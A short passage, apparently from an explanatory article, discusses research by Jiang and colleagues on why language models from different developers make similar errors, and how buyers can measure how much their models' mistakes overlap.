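Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may respond similarly because they were trained on shared data or on text from other models, but say that the causes "remain unclear" because developers keep training details private. Testing these explanations would require training models that differ in only one respect, such as the source of their data, and comparing their errors.

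Until then, a buyer who wants models that fail differently can test them on questions from the intended task that have reliable answers, and count how often they get the same questions wrong. The developers' names aren't a reliable guide to which models fail differently.
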